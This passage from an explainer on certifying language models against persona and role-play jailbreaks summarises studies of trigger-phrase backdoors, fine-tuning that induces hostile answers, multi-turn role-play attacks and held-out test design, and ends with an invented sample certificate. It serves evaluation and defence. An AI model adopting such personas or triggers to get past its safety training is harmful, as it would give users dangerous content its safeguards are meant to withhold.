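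Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of many well-known models by persisting over several turns, using tactics that included role-play. An auditor whose claim covers long conversations needs to test both hostile and non-hostile ones.

### Fine-tuned characters and the framings that suit them

Fine-tuning can give a model a character that opens a weakness an existing persona list would miss. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on everyday advice written in the voice of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests inside framings that suited the trained character. The attack success rate was 0% or 1% for the original models and 45% to 81% for the fine-tuned ones, counting only responses that the judge found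 to contain usable harmful content. Both sets of models received the same framings, so the training created the weakness, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the effect comes from the match between framing and character.

In a second experiment, Su and colleagues trained models to adopt the character only after a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, these models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. With the phrase and a matching framing, the ASR was 44% to 95%. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed them.

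The cue can also be harmless and unintended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary helpful chat and code with security holes. They then asked open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted the answers that showed harmful or hostile intentions. When insecure code made up one fifth of the mix, such answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. They rose to 22.3% and 31.2% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. In a related test, models were trained on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples, and the code-like prompt still led to harmful or hostile answers.

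These rates come from open-ended questions and aren't ASRs, but they can still guide an audit of a fine-tuned model. The auditor should ask the developer what the training data looked like and write personas and framings that resemble it, including dull ones. For a model fine-tuned on customer emails, a persona who writes customer emails may be a better test than another villain.

### Predicting results the audit didn't collect

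In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found some regularity in how trained behaviour spreads. By "persona" they mean a habit instilled by training, such as giving unsafe advice, and they varied the topic of the questions instead of the character. For example, they trained five models on unsafe medical advice, then compared how often the models gave unsafe answers to medical questions and to questions on other topics, such as do-it-yourself repairs.

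The relationship becomes close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which turns each rate into a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 84% becomes about 1. The line is:

position on the new topic ≈ a + b × position on the trained topic

If a were −0.5 and b were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers 50% of the time on the trained topic would give them about 31% of the time on the new one, and a model that gave them 84% of the time would drop to about 54%.

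For each pair of topics, results for different models and most training settings fell near the same line. Mukherjee and colleagues also predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four models. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is perfect prediction. There were exceptions, such as OLMo-3-7B, whose slope from extreme sports to medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

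An auditor who has fully tested several models could try the same thing with personas, by fitting a line that relates each model's ASR on a small common set to its ASR on the full pool. This use of the method would be new, so the auditor should first check that the line predicts the full-pool ASR of a model left out of the fit. Even then, a model like OLMo could be far off the line, so the predictions are better for deciding what to test next than for passing a model.

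### Rules for reuse

The auditor can start with a common set of about six personas, ranging from the safest to the most dangerous on models already tested, plus the neutral baseline and an empty prompt. The wording, requests and judge should stay the same across models. With six personas and 380 requests, this takes 3,040 answers per model. This set is only for comparing models.

Each new model also needs a pilot of the whole list. For 24 personas, 50 requests each makes 1,200 answers. Each persona's ASR then has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, which is precise enough to show that low extraversion has become harmless or that a risk-taker has moved to the top. It makes sense to include the worst personas from earlier searches, since some of them work on other models too. If the rank correlation between the old and new orders is low, the auditor should first test more requests,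 because noise in the pilot also lowers it. If the orders still differ a lot, the auditor should redraw the strata and start a new search.

New personas or new tests become necessary when something else changes:

| What changed | What the auditor can keep | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, same family | The list and its strata | All ASRs |
| Model from another developer | The list | ASRs, strata and the search for the worst personas |
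| Fine-tuning | The list, to check for new failures | Personas and framings that resemble the training data |
| The deployment's system prompt | The requests and the judge | The full list with the new prompt in place, and personas the new prompt invites |
| Examples or steering added | The trait definitions | All ASRs, including those of personas that looked safe |
| Longer conversations | The list | Tests after harmless and hostile conversations |

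The system prompt is on this list because the choice of prompt can change a model's ASR a great deal, as Helm and colleagues showed in a test of 100 system prompts.

Developers can also update a hosted model without telling its users, so the auditor should rerun the common set on a schedule. For a persona with an ASR near 40% on 380 requests, a change of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. After a change that large, the auditor should treat the model as a new one and repeat the pilot.

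## Writing a certificate that does not depend on the chosen personas

A persona certificate is a written bound on a model's unsafe answers, together with a confidence level and a description of the personas and requests it covers. Another auditor who follows the same description with a new set of personas should reach the same verdict. The 4.3% result on which Llama-3.1-8B passed would not meet this standard, because the model fails the same threshold with most other sets of five personas from the table.

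A verdict can depend on the chosen personas because someone picked a favourable list or set the weights after seeing the results. This can also happen without bad faith, when a developer trains on a public list or a single team writes the whole pool.

### Fixing the rules and separating the jobs

Before testing, the auditor writes a file listing the population, the pool, the strata and their weights, the requests, the labelling rule, the number of personas and the pass mark. To prove later that nobody changed the file, the auditor can publish its hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents. The hash changes if anyone alters a single character, but it doesn't reveal the contents, so the auditor can fix the list in advance and still keep it secret.

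A fixed list can still be biased. An auditor who has spent a week chatting with the model can write rules that happen to favor it, and a hash won't reveal this. The remedy is for one group to write the pool, another to draw the sample and a third to run the tests.

The data company Scale AI separated two of these jobs for a benchmark of 1,000 adversarial prompts. Its *Adversarial Robustness* page marks the benchmark as retired in January 2025. The person who selected the prompts hadn't written any of them or seen any model's answers. Writers produced 91.5% of the prompts without a particular model in mind. The other 8.5% could have been harder on the models their writers targeted, a bias that *Position* (2025), a critique of safety evaluations, lists among the field's common faults.

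Third parties can practically use random draws to test even frontier models. In the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes testing four models with 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random from more than 60 published techniques, and 500 that experts helped compose. It counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

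| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If the 1,000 random attacks were independent draws, the zero counts support a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the share of such attacks that are universal jailbreaks for either model. The 500 expert-guided attacks allow no such calculation, but they found far more weaknesses in the other two models than the random attacks did, so a certificate should report both kinds of test. Both used only public techniques. FAR.AI calls the standard it published with the results a floor and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

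### Personas the developer has never seen

The auditor can hold some personas back until the final test to guard against a developer who trains on the published ones, and can also measure the problem.

Suppose the auditor draws 80 personas, splits them at random, publishes 40 and keeps the other 40 private. A year later, a new model has an ASR of 6% on the public half and 14% on the private half. If the personas vary as much as those in the running example, chance would typically produce a difference of about 2.7 points, so a gap of 8 points is strong evidence that the developer's training covered the public half. The certificate should use the 14%. Without a random split, the gap could instead arise because the private personas are more villainous.

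Some public schemes already keep test items private, which a certificate of this kind needs. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of 1,010 adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, makes 500 of them public and keeps a private set to prevent contamination. Gray Swan, a security company, keeps all the items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private for the same reason.

Testing a commercial model means sending the private personas to its developer's servers. Unless the developer agrees not to keep them, one audit is enough to spoil the set. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out a commitment under which signatories won't store or analyse the inputs or outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that external evaluations use "zero-data-retention settings". An outsider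 can't easily verify such a promise, so it is sensible to retire private personas after one or two uses and draw new ones.

Feedback can spoil a held-out set too. A developer who learns that the model did badly on the held-out villain personas can train on villains in general without seeing the persona texts. The model may really improve, but the held-out set can no longer measure that improvement fairly. Auditors can limit this problem by giving the developer only the overall result until the certificate is final.

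### Pools from separate teams

A random draw from one team's pool can't include personas the team didn't think of. If its members think of a persona as a set of personality traits, no sample will contain a fictional character such as Gandalf. Two or more teams should write lists from the same population description without seeing each other's.

Suppose three teams each write a pool of personas, and random samples from the pools give mean ASRs of 8%, 11% and 19%. The average is 12.7%, but a narrow interval based on hundreds of personas would describe only these three pools. For estimating what other teams would find, the sample size is three, and the 95% interval for the mean runs from zero to about 27%. Three teams are too few to generalize from, so the auditor should report each pool's result and apply the pass mark to the worst one. The auditor should also read the 19% team's personas to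 see what the other teams missed.

Independent test sets often exist already. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Because neither company had built its tests around the other's models, the exchange was a better check than either company's tests of its own models. Two persona auditors could similarly swap their pools of personas.

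Leaving out one stratum at a time is an easier check because it needs no new personas. In the running example, leaving out the single-trait or the combined-trait personas raises the mean to about 19%, and leaving out the Dark Triad lowers it to 14.9%. A fail at a 10% threshold therefore holds whichever stratum is left out. The check can't reveal a kind of character missing from every stratum.

### A bound over many weightings

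Even with a good pool of personas, readers will disagree about how to weight them. The auditor can calculate the highest mean that any set of weights within a stated limit would produce, instead of defending one set.

Let w be a persona's weight in the audit and q its weight under some other mix of users. The limit is that no persona may receive more than C times its audit weight:

highest mean = largest possible Σ (q × ASR), with 0 ≤ q ≤ C × w and Σ q = 1

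Moving weight from a safer persona to a more dangerous one raises the mean. The highest mean therefore comes from giving the worst persona its full allowance of C × w, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1, which happens when these personas cover 1/C of the audit weight. So the highest mean is the average ASR of the worst 1/C of the personas by weight, counting only part of the last persona if necessary. In finance, the same calculation gives the average loss on the worst days and is called expected shortfall.

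The lowest mean is the average of the safest 1/C. For the 24 personas on Llama-3.1-8B with equal audit weights, the results are:

| C | Personas that count at each end | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 12 | 7.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 4.5% | 34.3% |
| 24 | 1 | 2.7% | 41.4% |

At C = 1 the weights can't change, and at C = 24 one persona can take all the weight, so the highest mean is the worst persona's ASR. In a pool of 1,000 equally weighted personas, C = 24 would instead give the average ASR of the worst 42 or so.

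The auditor can also report the C at which the verdict changes. This model fails a 10% threshold under every weighting up to a C of about 1.5. Beyond that, some weightings would pass it. If the threshold were 30%, the model would pass for every C up to about 2.6. A reader who thinks villains deserve double weight can then see that the model still passes at 30%.

The auditor should choose C based on evidence about how much usage varies, and has to do so before seeing the results. For example, the earlier move from office software to a game gave villains seven times their original weight, so a certificate with C = 4 wouldn't cover that move.

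The bound relies on fewer personas than the mean does, so the auditor needs a larger sample for the same precision. With C = 4, for example, a sample of 24 personas leaves only six. The bound also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the top score in a search does. The auditor can instead pick the worst group on half of the requests and calculate its mean on the other half, but that estimate tends to be slightly low because the group may not be the true worst. Reporting both figures shows how much the upward bias matters.

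The bound covers only personas in the pool. A persona with zero weight in the audit still has zero weight after that weight is multiplied by C, so no value of C would have extended the bound to the more dangerous personas that the searches found for this model.

### Certifying a distribution of prompts

Statistical certification applies random sampling to whole prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues certify how often a model answers without bias when prompts differ only in the demographic group they mention. They define a distribution of prefixes, draw some at random, place them before the prompts, count the unbiased results and calculate an exact binomial confidence interval. They use three kinds of prefix: random token strings, mixtures of known jailbreak texts, and slightly altered versions of a jailbreak text's numerical representation inside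 the model.

An auditor can certify personas in the same way by drawing a new persona and a new request for every answer. If 1,000 such pairs produce 20 unsafe answers, the observed rate is 2% and the 95% upper limit is about 2.9%. The simple binomial formula is correct here because the auditor doesn't deliberately reuse any persona or request, which avoids the design effect that reduced 27,000 answers to an effective sample of 240. However, the auditor learns almost nothing about individual personas and can't calculate union coverage or the bound over weightings. This design therefore suits a large generator and a claim about the mean.

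The guarantee applies only to the distribution of prefixes that the auditor defines. Because the certified failure rate is an average over that distribution, it can be as low as 2% even if one of the prefixes bypasses the safety training every time.

Work on harmless variation has the same limitation. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify models against random edits that don't change a prompt's meaning, such as typos or a different layout. Their limit on how far an output can move is the average shift the edits cause plus an allowance for random spread. They show that controlling the spread isn't enough when the average shift is large, and reduce that shift by subtracting a correction from the model's output.

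They tested three open models on classification tasks, with 200 examples per task and 200 altered versions of each example. They set aside 15% of the data for certificates covering a wider population of examples, and used separate prompt formats for training, testing and certification. An auditor should also separate the formats, because if every persona prompt begins "You are", both the defence and the certificate may apply only to prompts that begin that way.

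Such certificates can carry over to a different distribution if the reweighting is limited. If no format becomes more than C times as common as in the test, the chance of breaking the certified limit grows at most C-fold, so a 5% chance becomes at most 10% when C is 2. The same rule works for persona results when the auditor has only a summary. For example, if at most 5% of personas exceed a bar, they can receive at most 20% of the weight when C is 4. However, doubling the running example's mean gives a bound of 34.6%, much looser than the 27.2% from the full list of ASRs. The rule also does not cover formats that never occurred in the test.

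### Models trained to resist personas

Developers can train a model to resist personas directly, which makes independent test personas more important. Li, Wen and colleagues trained models towards the persona-invariant refusal described earlier. They kept 100 personas that had got unsafe answers to at least 60% of requests, were under 120 tokens long and differed from one another in meaning. For each harmful request, training pulled the model's answer under a persona towards the answer it would give without one. They also trained on ordinary harmless tasks and on preference pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They had a model rewrite a third of the answers to the harmless tasks in the voice of random personas, so that the trained model wouldn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm.

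These are the average ASRs over seven sets of requests, under test personas that weren't used in training:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Full method without the persona-consistency term | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The improvement is large, but simpler training achieved most of it. The consistency term accounts for the last 4.5 points on Qwen and the last 2 on Llama. Failures were most common on requests that were themselves jailbreak texts, at 17.6% and 13.3%. Role-playing quality barely changed on a Chinese role-play benchmark, so the models hadn't just stopped playing characters. The main drawback, reported earlier, was that the models refused more harmless requests.

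The test personas were only partly independent of the training personas. The researchers evolved the test personas on a different model, Qwen3-Max, and started from descriptions of Myers–Briggs personality types rather than fictional characters. But they used the same rewriting instructions for both groups, and the same judge, WildGuard, to guide the training search and score the final test. The test personas were also weaker against Llama. Before the defence, they reached 30.2%, while personas evolved against Llama averaged 61.0% on the same seven sets. A stricter test would run a new search against the trained model, using another team's personas and a different judge.

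Pang and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained one safe character into the model. They had Qwen3-Max invent an honest, kind and competent person, then respond in that person's voice to personality questionnaires, everyday scenarios and a few harmful requests. They fine-tuned models on the responses without mentioning the character.

This worked well on base models, which have had no assistant training. The average ASR of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.8% to 8.7%, compared with 15.3% after ordinary refusal training on about the same amount of text. When the researchers forced its answer to begin with an agreement, the model failed 16.5% of the time instead of 42.6%. It fully answered only 54% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, though that was more than the 30% it answered after ordinary refusal training.

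The gains were small or absent on models that already had safety training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went from 24.1% to 21.9%, and ordinary refusal training did slightly better, at 20.6%. On a set of DAN-style jailbreaks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct stayed at 7.2%, while ordinary refusal training reduced it to 1.3%. Companies deploy models like these, so this method isn't yet a reason to relax an audit.

Pang and colleagues held out subjects of harm rather than personas. They trained on half of the 36 subjects in a Chinese collection and seven of the 13 in an English one, then tested on all of them. The results are good evidence that the safe character carries over to new subjects, but the only evidence on new personas comes from public jailbreak templates, many of them years old. If a developer has used either kind of training, the auditor should ask for the training personas and remove close matches from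 the held-out set.

### What public schemes disclose about role-play

A buyer may hope that a public safety score already covers personas. Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index in December 2026 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026) that combines four public evaluations with one by Artificial Analysis, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score averages refusals on harmful requests and compliance on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

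A combined score can be a sensible guide for choosing between models, but it can't serve as a persona certificate. Suppose role-play were one of ten equally weighted techniques in one of five equally weighted evaluations. If a model's failure rate under role-play rose by 50 percentage points, its combined score would fall by only one point. A certificate would need to report the role-play result separately, with the number of personas and where they came from.

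Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without any safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated user would face in each case. But a closed model's good score may come partly from a separate filter, so the score by itself can't support a claim about the model's safety training.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Its main measure, the resilience gap, is the drop in a model's safety score when requests come with an attack. The resilience gap is built like the persona gap, but it averages over different kinds of attack, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to role-play.

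Reporting by stratum would fix this in both schemes. *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 closed models by Cisco, which sells AI security products, recommends that organizations report each release's results by attack strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), role-play and persona adoption was one of five strategy families behind most of the successful multi-turn attacks, and the most and least exposed models differed widely within each family.

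### Secrecy and reproducibility

Keeping personas secret protects the next audit and avoids publishing working attacks. But readers then have to trust the auditor, because a secret list could favour the model, be badly written or be much smaller than claimed. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that outsiders couldn't corroborate private evaluators' pre-release safety tests, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them.

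Publishing the full list of personas lets anyone repeat the test immediately, but a year later a good score may show only that the developer has read the list.

For most audits, the best compromise is to publish a random half of the personas. Outsiders can rerun the public half on the certified version and check the labels. Because the split is random, the two halves should give results that agree within sampling error on a model that hasn't trained on either, so checking the public half also indirectly checks the private one. The auditor can publish a hash of the private half at the start, let a second auditor inspect it in confidence, and release most of it when the certificate expires. The few personas that work as general-purpose attacks should stay private even then.

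The auditor has no good reason to withhold the population description, weights, labelling rule, sampling code or results for each stratum. Publishing them doesn't help a developer train on particular texts, and without them a reader can't tell what the percentage describes.

### A model certificate

The scope of a certificate has to include settings that look minor. Help Net Security reports that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its attack success rate in multi-turn attacks, from 88%, and that Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that showed such a difference. Conversation length also matters. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from about 18% in single-turn tests to 73% in multi-turn ones, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better in multi-turn tests and had the lowest rate of all 15 models, about 8%. A certificate for one setting or conversation length shouldn't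 be used for another.

This is what a certificate could look like, with an invented model and invented numbers:

> The auditor tested Model M, version 2.1, through the developer's public service from 11 to 22 January 2027, with reasoning on, the standard content filter active and a temperature of 0.7. The results apply to the model and filter together. The population is every English character description of up to 500 words that the developer's usage policy allows in a system prompt. Two teams independently wrote 2,000 such descriptions each, and a third organization drew 150 at random from each pool. The developer had seen none of them and agreed not to store them. The auditor gave the model the same 380 harmful requests under each persona, in single-turn conversations. With personas weighted equally, the mean attack success rate (ASR), corrected for the judge's errors, was 3.1%, with a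 95% interval of 2.2% to 4.0% for new personas and requests from the same sources. Without a persona, the rate was 0.8%. The two pools averaged 2.6% and 3.6%, and leaving out any one stratum keeps the mean between 2.7% and 3.4%. If no persona in the pools receives more than four times its weight in this audit, the mean is at most 9.9%, with 95% confidence. Two of the 300 personas had a measured ASR above 15%. After allowing for measurement error, at most 2.1% of the personas in the pools have a true ASR above 20%, also with 95% confidence. A separate search of 5,000 personas found one with an ASR of 31%, confirmed on new requests, and users who search for longer may find personas with higher rates. The model refused 4.0% of harmless requests with personas and 3.1% without. This certificate does not cover other languages, longer conversations, personas given through example dialogues, fine-tuned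 or steered versions, or kinds of character absent from both pools. It expires on 31 July 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its default system prompt, the reasoning setting or the filter, if usage records show any kind of character at more than four times its weight in the audit, or if a monthly rerun of the common persona set differs from the original by more than chance would explain. Renewal requires newly drawn held-out personas.
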